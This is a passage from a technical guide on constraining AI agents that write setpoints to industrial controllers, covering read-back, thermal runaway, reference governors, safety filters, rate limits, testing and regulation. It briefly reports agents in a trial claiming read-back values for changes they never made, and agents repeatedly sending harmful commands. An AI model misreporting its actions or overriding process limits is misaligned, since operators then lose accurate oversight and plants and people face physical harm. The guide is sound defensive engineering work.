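3. If it doesn't match, report a failure, store the value actually in the PLC and look for a refusal in the event log.
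4. If the PLC cannot be reached, report the outcome as unknown and refuse further setpoint writes until a reading arrives.

The gateway should do this itself, because agents in Joo and Kim's trial reported read-back values for changes they had never made.

Resending a write command after a lost connection can reverse a change made while the connection was down. Suppose the gateway writes 55 °C, the connection breaks, and an operator lowers the setpoint to 45 °C before it recovers. Resending the write would raise the setpoint by 10 °C and reverse the operator's decision. Repeating a command that toggles a valve would also return the valve to its old position. Penkov and colleagues' software therefore repeats only read commands after a reconnection. otgate's documentation describes one retry after a dropped connection, with no exception for writes. It would be safer to read the setpoint first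 and repeat all the checks before any new attempt.

Some retries are necessary. In five executions on the sputtering machine, the first pressure setpoint after a run had no effect until the agent wrote it again. Each time, the agent read the log and the machine's status before retrying.

A matching setpoint shows only that the PLC holds the right number. To find out whether the heater responds, the gateway also has to track the measured temperature long enough to account for the reactor's lag. One reading isn't enough. In one sputtering recipe, a step that was supposed to wait for a certain pressure ended at the first reading past the target, during a brief surge of gas, and the pressure never settled at the target.

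Read-back also cannot reveal a fault that no sensor measures. In the same run, an operator forgot to load the glass, and the machine carried out every step of the recipe on the empty holder because it had no way to detect that the glass was missing.

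## Slow, permitted commands that still do harm

A command can pass every check and take effect as intended, yet still do harm because the value was wrong for the process. The reactor policy compares a requested value with fixed limits, earlier values and an on/off signal, but it doesn't calculate what the reactor will do at the new setpoint.

In OperAItor, the simulated acetone plant, the agents could write setpoints only within permitted ranges. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that these ranges don't guarantee a safe outcome. One agent stayed within its range when it lowered the level setpoint of a leaking drum, but the change made the plant stop earlier.

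### A reaction that outgrows its cooling

So far the setpoint has been the target temperature of the reactor's contents. Suppose instead that it sets the temperature of the liquid in the jacket around the vessel, with the same limits, and that the reaction releases heat. The jacket removes this heat as long as it is cooler than the contents.

Binous and Higgins (2012), in *The Semenov Model*, describe the standard simple model of such a reactor. It assumes that the contents have the same temperature throughout, and finds the temperature at which heat production equals heat loss:

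production = A e^(−E/RT)

loss = h(T − Tⱼ)

T is the temperature of the reactor's contents in kelvin, Tⱼ is the jacket temperature, and R is the gas constant. The activation energy E determines how strongly warming speeds up the reaction, and A and h are constants for the particular reactor. Heat production grows roughly exponentially with temperature, while heat loss grows linearly.

With a cool jacket the two curves cross, and the contents settle at the lower crossing. Warming the jacket shifts the loss line until it only touches the production curve. At that point the values are equal, and so are the slopes:

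A e^(−E/RT) = h(T − Tⱼ)

(E/RT²) A e^(−E/RT) = h

Dividing the first equation by the second gives the critical difference between contents and jacket:

T − Tⱼ = RT²/E

For contents at 350 K (77 °C) and an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol, this is about 10 K. If the jacket gets any warmer, the reaction produces more heat than the jacket can remove, and the contents keep warming until the reactants run out, which is called thermal runaway. The table shows results for a made-up reactor whose critical point is at a jacket temperature of 67 °C.

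| Jacket | Contents settle at | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 50.7 °C | 0.7 °C |
| 60 °C | 62.3 °C | 2.3 °C |
| 65 °C | 69.9 °C | 4.9 °C |
| 66 °C | 72.2 °C | 6.2 °C |
| 67 °C | 77 °C | 10 °C |
| 68 °C | They never settle | |

Suppose an agent raises the jacket setpoint from 60 to 68 °C by 1 °C per hour. Every write passes the range check, the rate check and the cumulative limit, and no emergency shutdown is active. Once the jacket is at 68 °C, the contents can't settle at any temperature, so a slower ramp would only delay the runaway. The readings provide a warning, since the step from 66 to 67 °C warms the contents by nearly 5 °C, but the policy doesn't check them.

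A runaway can begin gradually. Suppose the contents would follow the jacket with a time constant of 10 minutes if there were no reaction, and they are at 77 °C when the jacket reaches 68 °C. They warm by only 0.1 °C per minute at first and take about 45 minutes to reach 85 °C. They take only 8 more minutes to reach 95 °C, and about two minutes after that the temperature in the model rises without limit.

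The trip at 85 °C could still save this reactor if it cooled the jacket quickly. Above about 97 °C, even a 20 °C jacket would remove less heat than the reaction produces. A loop that measures the temperature of the contents and adjusts the jacket can also hold a reactor beyond the critical difference, but only while it can still increase the cooling. Once the cooling valve is fully open, the same calculation applies.

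The critical point also moves as the equipment ages. In *The thermal explosion revisited*, Barenblatt, Bell and Crutchfield calculate that insulating part of a cylindrical vessel's wall reduces the largest safe size of the vessel. In the example, deposits that block 20% of the cooling lower the highest workable jacket temperature from 67 to 64.8 °C. A setpoint of 66 °C, which was safe with a clean wall, then leads to a runaway even though no new command has been sent.

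### Settings that are safe only separately or in one mode

Doubling the reactant concentration doubles the heat production at any temperature. This lowers the critical jacket temperature by 10 × ln 2, or about 7 °C, to 60 °C.

| | Jacket at 58 °C | Jacket at 64 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Normal concentration | Contents settle at 59.8 °C | Contents settle at 68.1 °C |
| Double concentration | Contents settle at 62.9 °C | Runaway |

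If one agent controls the feed and another the jacket, each can make a change that would be safe by itself. With separate ranges for the two tags, an engineer who permits the double concentration has to keep the jacket below 60 °C at all times. This gives up 7 °C whenever the concentration is normal. A joint rule permits more:

Tⱼ + 10 ln c < 67 °C

where c is the concentration relative to normal. A gateway could easily compute this, but somebody has to derive the rule first, and it is already a small model of the process.

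*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a joint check for computing infrastructure in which separate agents manage computing load, power, cooling and optical links. A coordination layer tests whether the agents' proposals satisfy all constraints together. If no combination does, the system stays as it is and an operator receives an explanation of the conflict. That is a sensible default for many systems, but leaving the setpoint unchanged is not enough when a reactor is already overheating.

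The harm can also appear in another part of the plant. In one OperAItor scenario, the valve that releases hydrogen from the reactor gradually lost capacity. An unchecked agent responded by repeatedly reducing the feed and changing the pressure setpoint. These changes upset the balance between the reactor and the distillation column, and the column's drum ran low. The plant stopped about 237 minutes into the run, after the original fault had ended.

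Other settings are safe in only one operating mode. A jacket at 75 °C is harmless while the vessel contains only cleaning water but causes a runaway during the reaction. A single range that allows for cleaning is therefore too wide for production. Separate ranges for each mode would fix this, provided that the gateway reads the mode from the PLC rather than from the agent.

OperAItor's fixed rules distinguish normal, upset and emergency operation. They forbid setpoint changes in an emergency and require evidence about the pressure before an agent may open a valve that rapidly releases gas. In an offline test, the rules blocked 12 of 20 deliberately improper proposals made by a program. Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge that an action can satisfy all these rules and still have a bad effect, because the rules don't predict what the plant will do.

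### Oscillation within the rate limit

Suppose the setpoint is again the target for the contents, and the control loop is poorly damped. After a disturbance the temperature swings up and down every 20 minutes, and the swings die away slowly. If the setpoint moves up and down with the same period, each change reinforces the swing. For a simple loop of this kind, the temperature eventually swings

1/(2ζ)

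times as far as the setpoint, where ζ is the damping ratio. A loop with ζ = 0 would swing forever, and one with ζ = 1 returns without overshooting. With ζ = 0.1, the amplification is five.

An agent could switch the setpoint between 68 and 72 °C every ten minutes. Each 4 °C step is within the rate limit, and the hourly drift never exceeds 4 °C. The part of this square wave that matches the loop's period has an amplitude of about 2.5 °C, which the loop amplifies until the temperature swings nearly 13 °C either side of 70 °C. The temperature reaches almost 83 °C, although the setpoint never exceeds 72 °C.

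An agent that is trying to help can keep the oscillation going if it reads the temperature every ten minutes and writes a setpoint of 68 °C when the reading is above 70 °C and 72 °C when it is below. According to *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026), giving an agent authority over a control loop can add decision delays and switching between strategies. Both can destabilise a loop that works well with a constant setpoint.

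A limit on total movement would help here, since the setpoint moves a total of 24 °C per hour. Improving the loop's damping would help more, because it also makes oscillations from other causes die away faster.

In rotating machines, a constant setpoint can cause harmful vibration. Suppose a fan may run at up to 3,000 rpm, but its shaft vibrates strongly between 1,750 and 1,850 rpm. A setpoint of 1,800 rpm is within the permitted range but could damage the bearings. A strict rate limit prolongs the vibration when the fan passes through this band, which takes two seconds at 50 rpm per second but 100 seconds at 1 rpm per second. The drive therefore needs a rule that forbids setpoints inside the band and makes the fan cross it quickly.

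### On/off commands whose harm builds up

A range check can't reject an on/off command, because both values are normal. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* describes a 2026 report of an intruder who held valves open in an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system and destroyed its compressors. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system.

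The article attributes this to a human attacker, but an agent's mistake could cause similar damage. The damage depended on the valves staying open while the rest of the system ran. Because a gateway acts only when a command arrives, logic in the PLC has to limit how long a valve stays open, or stop a machine when its sensors show unsuitable conditions. That logic has to stay active when somebody takes the valve out of automatic control.

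Help Net Security argues that such damage has been rare because few intruders understand the machinery, and that language models could supply the missing knowledge. The evidence that models could do this is limited so far. In the main example, a model recognised the importance of an industrial gateway at a Mexican water utility, but the attack on the gateway failed.

### Decisions based on a false reading

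The Swedish research institute RISE tested how AI agents handle a wrong reading in a simulated sawmill. According to the news site etn.se, the agents monitored a timber dryer, diagnosed faults and could request actions within preset limits. A humidity sensor gradually began to give false values. None of the models identified the fault, and the simulated timber was damaged without any alarm.

A control loop can hide sensor drift. If the loop is set to hold humidity at 60% and the sensor reads 10 percentage points too high, the loop dries the air to 50% while the screen still shows 60%. A rate check doesn't trigger because the setpoint hasn't changed, and an alarm that compares the reading with fixed limits stays off because the reading is still 60%. This may be why no alarm sounded, although etn.se doesn't explain it. The site also doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, so the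 result shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, says that an agent's tools limit how well it can perform, because they determine what it can see, and how much harm it can do, because they determine which actions it can take. RISE is working on adding context to plant data, such as what a sensor measures, where it is and which values are plausible there. For example, a temperature of 50 °C is normal in a timber dryer but could indicate a serious fault in a cooling system. But plausible ranges alone would not have revealed the drift, because a humidity of 60% would look plausible throughout.

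Comparing several measurements works better. OperAItor includes a statistical monitor that learns how 34 process measurements and eight controller outputs normally vary together. Within a minute, it confirmed a sudden 1.2 bar error in a pressure reading. It took 8.5 minutes to detect a valve that failed gradually, and its developers did not test it on a sensor that drifts as slowly as the one in the dryer. Detecting the pressure error early would have left plenty of time to act, because without intervention the error stopped the plant only after about three hours.

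Once the monitor detects an anomaly, the agent still has to work out the cause. When the monitor first confirmed a fault, GPT-5 nano ranked a true fault first in 15 of the 20 scenarios, and a fixed diagnostic procedure did so in 14. Some errors confused a restricted vent with a wrong pressure reading, two faults that call for different responses.

### Passing only part of a change

Giving an agent more information doesn't reliably prevent harmful commands. In additional OperAItor trials with GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, supplying an operating manual, details of the control loops or descriptions of how the process behaves did not consistently improve outcomes. In several trials, both models kept issuing commands to return more liquid from the drum to the column while the drum was already running empty.

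The alternative is to calculate the consequences outside the agent. A **reference governor** is a program between the requested setpoint and the control loop that passes on the largest part of a change that its model predicts to be safe. If v₀ is the present setpoint and r the requested one, the governor applies

v = v₀ + κ(r − v₀)

where κ lies between 0 and 1. It chooses the largest κ for which every limit would hold if the setpoint then stayed at v. After a short interval it repeats the calculation with new readings.

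Suppose the jacket of the example reactor is at 60 °C, an agent requests 68 °C, and the contents must stay at or below 72 °C. The governor could find the answer in a few trials:

1. The full change (κ = 1) leads to a runaway, so it fails.
2. Half the change puts the jacket at 64 °C. The contents settle at 68.1 °C, so this passes.
3. Three quarters puts the jacket at 66 °C. The contents settle at 72.2 °C, so this just fails.
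4. Further trials lead to κ = 0.74 and a jacket setpoint of 65.9 °C.

A rate limiter would still reach 68 °C, only more slowly. The governor stays at 65.9 °C no matter how often the agent repeats its request. If the only problem were a temporary overshoot, the governor would allow the rest of the change once the temperature had settled.

When no change is safe, the governor sets κ = 0 and keeps the present setpoint. This is acceptable as long as the earlier prediction that the setpoint is safe remains correct. A sudden disturbance, such as a loss of cooling, can make even the present setpoint unsafe, and the governor then needs another way to respond.

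The temperature the governor permits also depends on its model of the reactor. If deposits have reduced the cooling by 20% but the model is still based on a clean wall, the governor permits 65.9 °C, although the reactor runs away above 64.8 °C. Building the 20% loss into the model lowers the limit to 64.4 °C. That is 1.5 °C lower than necessary when the wall is clean, and a larger loss of cooling would still make it unsafe.

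### Replacing a dangerous command

Keeping the present setpoint or refusing a command can be dangerous. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that steers a car towards an obstacle. A car 26 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second has 2.6 seconds before impact, and a filter that only blocks the agent's output would let it crash.

Their **predictive safety filter** has three parts. A monitor estimates the closest the system will ever come to failure, measured as a distance, if it takes the agent's proposed action and then does everything possible to avoid failure. A fallback policy supplies the safest available action. An override rule passes the agent's action unchanged if the estimated distance is positive, and otherwise uses the fallback action.

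This gives the agent more freedom than the reference governor does. For the reactor, a perfect filter might at first let the agent set the jacket to 68 °C, because the contents warm slowly and later cooling could still prevent failure. It would start cooling only when further delay would make failure unavoidable. Small errors in the prediction matter most at that moment, so a plant would need to set the failure temperature well below the one at which real damage occurs.

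Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model to act as both monitor and fallback policy. They report that it steered other agents away from collisions in simulated driving and overspending in simulated shopping, while still letting them perform their tasks. But the mathematical guarantee applies only to the exact calculation, which the trained model approximates, so this kind of filter is less predictable than a simple rate check.

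A third approach, often called a Simplex architecture, hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. Suppose the fallback controller only cools the jacket to 40 °C, and an engineer has shown that this returns the contents to a safe temperature from any temperature below 85 °C. A switch could take control from the agent at 80 °C. The plant's safety would then depend on the switch, the fallback controller, the sensors and the cooling, but not on the agent's judgement.

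The verification has to cover the time the jacket takes to cool, because the contents keep warming in the meantime. The plant also needs a rule for returning control to the agent, which could repeat the same command if it regained control immediately.

A switch can respond to the agent's performance as well as the plant's state. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in organisations, surveys industrial designs in which a simulation tests each proposed action. If the agent uses up its permitted attempts without finding an acceptable action, a cautious fallback policy or a human operator takes over.

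### Choosing between controllers

An **override selector** handles conflicting demands without prediction. When several controllers each calculate a value for the same piece of equipment, the selector passes on the highest or the lowest.

Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, explains this with a cow barn that has one fan. The carbon dioxide concentration should stay below 1,000 parts per million (ppm), which may need a faster fan. The temperature should stay above 5 °C, which may need a slower one. On a cold day, suppose the normal fan speed is 50%, the temperature controller calculates 20% and the carbon dioxide controller calculates 35%. The selectors work in sequence:

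1. A minimum selector compares 50% with 20% and passes 20%.
2. A maximum selector compares 20% with 35% and passes 35%.

The fan runs at 35%, so the air stays acceptable but the barn may cool below 5 °C. If the selectors were in the opposite order, the fan would run at 20% and the carbon dioxide could exceed its limit. The last selector has priority, so an engineer has to decide in advance which limit matters more.

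The priorities can change as conditions get worse. In a second version, Skogestad adds a heater and lets the carbon dioxide rise above 1,000 ppm if the barn reaches 0 °C, because freezing is then the greater problem. At 3,000 ppm, air quality takes priority again, even if the temperature falls further. The control worked well in simulation, but Skogestad warns that measurement noise can make some designs switch rapidly back and forth.

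Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, use language-model agents in this structure. Each agent replaces one controller and regulates one measured quantity, while a separate coordinator applies the selectors. In a simulation of four days in a dairy barn, agents based on the small model Qwen 2.5 7B acted every five minutes and recorded reasons for their decisions. The study tested a coordinator with fixed rules and one based on the language model Claude.

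According to Nogueira and Skogestad, the coordinator resolves every conflict by fixed priority, whatever the agents write. This can be true only if fixed rules make the final choice. Fixed priority also doesn't check whether the winning request is correct. If the carbon dioxide agent misreads the air as clean and requests 0%, the maximum selector passes the temperature agent's request for 20%, and the air gets worse. A conventional controller in the highest-priority position would remove this risk.

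In such an arrangement, the example reactor could have a conventional controller that measures the temperature of the contents and calculates the jacket temperature that would hold them at 72 °C. A minimum selector then applies the lower of this value and the agent's setpoint. When the agent requests 68 °C, the controller takes over as the contents approach 72 °C and lowers the jacket to about 65.9 °C. If deposits reduce the cooling by 20%, the jacket settles at 64.4 °C without anyone updating a model.

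For this slow runaway, the selector is therefore safer than a governor with an outdated model. But it responds only to what has already happened, so the temperature can overshoot 72 °C if the jacket is slow to cool. If a reaction speeds up faster than the jacket can respond, only a prediction would limit the agent early enough.

### What a prediction depends on

*AI for Control Systems*, from the German particle-physics laboratory DESY, reports that some organisations already test setpoints on a digital twin, a simulation that follows a particular plant, before they write them. But full simulations "do not scale economically" across many assets, so the laboratory sees a need for simpler tests. A one-line rule for jacket temperature and concentration would be one such test.

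Even a perfect simulation doesn't guarantee a better outcome. OperAItor's 30-minute simulation used an exact copy of the simulated plant, but it reduced plant stops under GPT-5 nano only when the model made repeated decisions. In those runs, the first proposal passed the test for full recovery in only 3% of decisions. If no proposal passed, the program could still choose the best one that improved on doing nothing. For the leaking drum, it reduced the feed and changed a column temperature, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

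A check can also allow a runaway if its forecast ends too early. In the earlier example, the contents warm from 77 °C to only about 81 °C in the first half hour after the jacket reaches 68 °C, so a check that looks 30 minutes ahead for a trip at 85 °C would accept the setpoint. The governor avoids this by predicting the temperature at which the contents will settle, but that is harder to predict for a large plant than for a single vessel.

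The simulation delay mentioned earlier for Mistral 7B raised GPT-5 nano's average time per event-driven decision from 8 to 118 seconds. The reactor would hardly change in two minutes at the start of a runaway, but between 85 and 95 °C it warms by more than 1 °C per minute, so the forecast's starting point would be out of date by the time the model decided.

Predictive checks, like the interlocks discussed earlier, depend on accurate sensors. If the jacket thermometer reads 2 °C low, a governor that permits 65.9 °C allows a true jacket temperature of 67.9 °C, which causes a runaway. The override controller doesn't need an accurate jacket reading, but if the thermometer in the contents reads 5 °C low, the controller tries to hold the contents at a true temperature of 77 °C, the critical temperature. OperAItor's trials don't show how well predictive checks work with such errors, because the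 simulation always started from the true state of the plant, even when the fault was a wrong reading.

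## Setting the limits and testing them

otgate's documentation gives no reason for the reactor policy's figure of 5 °C per minute. An engineer can derive a limit from the distance between the temperature and the trip, and the time people need to notice a problem and stop it.

Emerson's *Operational Limits*, a 2026 white paper from a supplier of control systems, uses the term "safety margin" for the band between the point where operators get an alert and the point where the safety system acts. The band should give operators enough time to correct the deviation. If M is its width and t the time they need, the fastest acceptable change is

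R = M / t

Suppose the alert comes at 80 °C, which is also the highest permitted setpoint, and the trip at 85 °C. Operators need two minutes to notice the alert, four to find the cause and one to act, and the temperature takes three more to stop rising. The limit is then 5 °C in 10 minutes, or 0.5 °C per minute, which is a tenth of the rate the policy allows.

The range check should keep the setpoint at or below 80 °C, so the rate limit matters mainly when something else is wrong. For example, the control loop's thermometer might read 6 °C low while the alert and the trip share a separate, accurate one. As an agent raises the setpoint from 74 to 79 °C, the true temperature then rises from 80 to 85 °C. Operators have about one minute between the alert and the trip if the temperature rises at 5 °C per minute, and ten if it rises at 0.5 °C per minute.

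The limit doesn't help against heating that the setpoint doesn't cause. In the worst case assumed earlier, the reactor heats up by 20 °C per minute and crosses the margin in 15 seconds, so only the trip is fast enough.

A cooler reactor is further from the trip, so it can safely change faster. The table applies the same ten minutes to the hottest point of each band.

| Setpoint | Distance to the trip at the top of the band | Limit |
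|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 °C | 25 °C | 2.5 °C per minute |
| 60 to 70 °C | 15 °C | 1.5 °C per minute |
| 70 to 75 °C | 10 °C | 1 °C per minute |
| 75 to 80 °C | 5 °C | 0.5 °C per minute |

With these bands, moving from 40 to 80 °C takes about 30 minutes, compared with 80 minutes at a constant 0.5 °C per minute. The policy's rate of 5 °C per minute would leave ten minutes only at temperatures below 35 °C, which are outside the permitted range.

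The response time is the least certain number here, and Emerson gives no typical value. A plant can measure its own response time from drills and alarm records, and should use the slowest shift's time rather than the average.

### Waiting for the plant to respond

A rate limit doesn't stop an agent from acting again before its first change has taken effect. Suppose the reactor is at 60 °C and follows its setpoint with a time constant of 30 minutes, and an agent is trying to bring it to 64 °C. Each time the agent reads the temperature, it raises the setpoint by any shortfall from 64 °C or lowers it by any excess.

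| Time between changes | Highest setpoint | Highest temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68.1 °C | 65.6 °C |
| 30 minutes | 65.5 °C | 64.8 °C |
| 90 minutes | 64.2 °C | 64.2 °C |

Every write in the first row passes the original policy's checks. The agent overshoots because only 28% of a change has appeared after ten minutes, and it requests more to make up the missing 72%. Three time constants is a sensible wait, because 95% of the change has appeared by then.

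On a slow plant that wait can be impractical. The Korean air-handling plant has a time constant of about three hours, so its agents would have to wait nine hours. It would be better there to let the agent make small changes more often and count them all against a cumulative limit with a nine-hour window. That window covers nearly all the warming still to come, whereas a one-hour window would stop counting a change when only 28% of its effect had appeared.

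### What strict limits cost

Under a limit of 0.5 °C per minute, an agent that raises the setpoint from 70 to 80 °C in steps of 0.5 °C needs 20 writes, and the reactor policy requires a person to approve each one. Somebody who receives a request every minute will soon approve them without looking.

Steps of 5 °C every ten minutes would need only two approvals and have the same average rate, but they give less protection because the heater may close a 5 °C gap in much less than ten minutes. A rate limiter in the PLC is better, provided the PLC also has the logic described earlier to cancel a ramp. The person approves the 80 °C target once, and the PLC ramps towards it at 0.5 °C per minute.

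Refusals also lead to more requests, and an agent that retries every ten seconds produces 360 refusals an hour. If the reply includes the earliest time at which the change could pass, the agent has less reason to retry, and otgate's cap on calls can stop one that retries anyway.

The more serious problem is that a limit that often blocks ordinary work puts pressure on staff to get round it. Somebody will raise the limit, type the agent's values at the operator's panel, or give the agent another route. If an engineer raises the limit from 0.5 to 5 °C per minute for one busy afternoon and forgets to restore it, the ten-minute margin shrinks to one minute, with no visible change on the operator's screen. A temporary change should therefore expire automatically and be recorded with the name of whoever made it and the reason.

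Emerson recommends tracking how often staff bypass safety interlocks, because frequent bypasses often come from failing instruments or faulty logic. Exceptions to a rate limit are worth tracking too. If they are frequent, the limit may be wrong, or the agent may be unable to do its task within it, as probably happened with the cumulative limit in the Korean trial.

### Recording and reviewing refusals

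According to Glama, otgate writes one line to its audit log for every call, recording the time, tag, value, decision, reason and whether the write took place. If several agents share the gateway, the line also identifies the agent. To reconstruct a rate decision, an investigator would also want the stored value and its time, the live setpoint and the version of the policy. The gateway doesn't force each line onto the disk, so the last few lines, which may matter most, could be lost in a power cut.

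CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian agencies that led the joint principles on AI in operational technology, advise plants to log AI activity under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines. An investigator can then tell whether the agent or an operator issued a 78 °C command.

Three events justify an immediate alarm: a write attempt during an emergency shutdown, an unreadable shutdown signal, and a run of perhaps five refusals in ten minutes. Other refusals can wait for a weekly review. The agencies warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes, and an alarm for every refused write would soon have that effect.

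The review should sort refusals by cause. If a refused request was reasonable, somebody should correct the limit or the agent's instructions. If it was dangerous, the review should establish why the agent made it and whether a similar request could pass. Emerson similarly treats a demand on an interlock as evidence that the earlier alarms and controls weren't sufficient.

Accepted writes need review too. An agent that holds the setpoint at 79.9 °C for a week may never have a write refused, yet it keeps the reactor close to its trip point. Emerson therefore recommends measuring how often and how long a process runs near its limits. The company sells tools for this, but the measurement is simple.

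### Tests and expected results

The tests below use the original policy figures. They assume that the rate check has a 5 °C cap, uses a monotonic clock and reads the live setpoint. Unless the table specifies otherwise, the setpoint has been at 50 °C for more than an hour, and a person approves every request that reaches the approval stage.

| Situation | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Long idle period | Write nothing for two hours, then request 58 °C | Refused: the step exceeds 5 °C |
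| Restart | Restart the gateway and request 58 °C at once | Refused, as before the restart |
| Clock jumps forward | Get 50 °C accepted, set the clock forward an hour, and request 54 °C ten seconds after the write | Refused: only ten seconds have passed |
| Clock jumps back | Get 50 °C accepted, set the clock back an hour, and request 54 °C a minute after the write | Accepted: a minute has passed |
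| Operator's change | Get 50 °C accepted, set 75 °C at the panel, and request 54 °C a minute after the write | Refused: the live setpoint would fall by 21 °C |
| Many small steps | Raise the setpoint by 2.5 °C every 30 seconds | Four steps accepted, the fifth refused at 62.5 °C |
| Unreadable interlock | Block access to the shutdown tag and request 51 °C | Refused, with an alarm |
| Lost connection | Cut the network just after the gateway sends 52 °C | The gateway reports an unknown outcome, doesn't resend, and refuses setpoint writes until it can read the PLC |
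| Urgent protective move | With the reactor at 78 °C and a request for 80 °C awaiting approval, send "cool now" | The heater turns off and the cooling valve opens at once, and the gateway cancels the request |

The values are chosen so that only one rule can refuse each request. A request for 200 °C after a restart would fail the range check however the gateway handled the restart, whereas 58 °C is within both the range and the cumulative limit. The tester should also compare the logged reason with the expected one and read the setpoint in the PLC. The tests also need writes that should be accepted, because a gateway that refused everything would pass most of the other tests.

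With its default settings, otgate would fail the restart test because it doesn't check the first write. The project's tests cover each policy rule, the saved rate history and a server that stops in the middle of a session. The test summary doesn't list any tests for long idle periods, clock jumps or changes by an operator.

The lost-connection test may also expose a problem in the log. otgate records a write during an outage as not executed, but that entry could be wrong if the connection breaks after the server has received the value.

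CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend testing AI systems in stages, first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic non-production systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. A simulated controller is enough for most of the tests in the table, but the last one needs a real heater and valve. Staff should repeat all the tests after every change to the policy, the gateway or the PLC program.

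### Trial running without writes

The tests cover only requests that an engineer thought of, so engineers also need to see what the plant's agent will request. otgate has a shadow mode for this. The gateway checks each request as usual, but when it would allow a write, it logs "WOULD execute" and sends nothing to the PLC.

A few weeks of this can show how often the agent requests changes, which limits it hits and how its choices compare with the operators'. If the gateway rejects half of the requests that operators consider sensible, the engineer can correct the limits before anyone is tempted to bypass them.

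The main weakness is that the plant never responds to the agent's requests. Suppose the agent requests 52.5 °C to improve the yield. The setpoint stays at 50 °C and the yield doesn't change, so the agent may request 52.5 °C again, or 60 °C because the first request seemed too small. After the first request, the log records how the agent behaves when its actions have no effect, which won't be the case in later operation.

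A trial without writes may also leave the cumulative limit untested. If the gateway measures each request from the unchanged setpoint, ten requests for 52.5 °C each count as a drift of 2.5 °C. In live operation, the fourth successive step of that size would have reached the limit. Such a trial also can't reveal a failed read-back, an oscillating control loop or two agents working against each other through the plant.

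Sample size is also a problem. Suppose the agent makes 20 requests a day and none of the first 300 is dangerous. If the requests are independent, the true rate of dangerous requests could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level, or one every five days on average.

Connecting the agent to a simulation that does respond closes some of these gaps. The next step could be to allow real writes within much narrower limits, for instance only between 58 and 62 °C and only during day shifts. otgate can't yet restrict writes to certain hours, so somebody would have to switch the agent's access on and off.

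### What the joint government principles recommend

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, for reasons of both safety and delay. They don't rule it out, but they urge caution with AI that influences control directly, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI changes control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to decide when a person steps in.

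A plant should also be able to continue without the AI. The agencies call for failsafe mechanisms that return a process to conventional automation or manual control at set thresholds, such as when the AI's performance drops too low. In the example reactor, the gateway alone doesn't do this, but the PLC could return to a fixed recipe after five refusals in ten minutes. The emergency procedures should cover failures of the AI and explain how to bypass or replace it.

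The advice that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions also affects the gateway's design. A model may propose a setpoint, but it shouldn't decide whether an interlock applies, a trip can be reset or a limit can be relaxed. All of this guidance is voluntary.

### European law on self-learning machines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, becomes binding on 20 January 2027. It covers assemblies with a drive system and at least one moving part, so a vessel with a motor-driven stirrer could fall under it, but a plain heated tank would not.

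For machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy, the control system must meet three requirements:

- It must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must allow people to correct the machine at all times.
- Where software performs a safety function, it must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year.

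In any control system, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. This requirement matters even more when a machine issues the commands. It also applies during a learning phase, so a self-learning controller may not widen its own safety limits.

A self-evolving machine-learning system that performs the safety function itself needs stricter approval, which involves an outside assessment body. An agent that only optimises a setpoint probably doesn't meet that description. A gateway might count as a safety component if a company sold it to protect people, even though it contains no AI. otgate's developers don't present it that way.

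It is unclear which AI systems count as self-evolving because the Regulation has no explicit technical definition, according to Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company. Most deployed models no longer learn, but Intertek argues that classification depends on a system's capabilities and not only on when it learned. Whether a language-model agent with fixed parameters counts as self-evolving is therefore open to dispute.

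The rules are also still changing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removes machinery from direct application of the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, notes that the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes.

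The new law also clarifies that an AI system intended only for optimisation or automation doesn't perform a safety function under the AI Act, and the provider determines the intended purpose. An agent sold to improve yield may therefore fall outside the strictest rules even if one of its setpoints could overheat a reactor. Much of the protection then depends on the limits the plant chooses.

### Read-only access or bounded writes

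Engineers disagree about whether an agent should be able to write control commands at all. Foster (2026), in *The Overlooked Industrial AI Race*, argues for keeping AI "out of certified control loops entirely". A poorly tested model update can damage equipment or hurt people, and in a power grid or a large factory the effects of one bad output can spread to other systems. Engineers can trace a fault in deterministic logic, but often can't tell why a model acted as it did. Foster prefers AI that advises, detects anomalies and predicts faults.

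Yet Foster also calls for permitted ranges, rate limits and safe states that the model can't override, which would be unnecessary if AI could never act. Foster seems to object to AI inside certified safety controls rather than to every write by an AI.

CISA and ASD's ACSC make a better argument for strict read-only access. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no permanent connection back in. An attacker who takes over the AI then lacks the path to the reactor that a gateway permitting writes would provide.

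An agent with read-only access can still influence the process through the operator. If it recommends 78 °C and a trusting operator types that at the panel, the command bypasses the gateway's rate check. The agencies warn that reliance on AI can erode people's attention and skills. Limits in the PLC are therefore useful even at a plant that doesn't let its agents write to the controller.

Existing OPC UA tools already let agents write without any limits, as otgate's developers point out. This is a good reason to add a gateway where agents already write, but it doesn't show that agents should be allowed to write.

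Speed is a stronger reason to let an agent act directly. In the OperAItor simulation, the plant tripped 6.9 minutes after one pump failed, so operators who needed ten minutes to act on an agent's advice would have been too late. An agent with permission to start the standby pump could prevent the trip, but so could a few lines of PLC code, and the agencies advise owners to consider established technology before AI.

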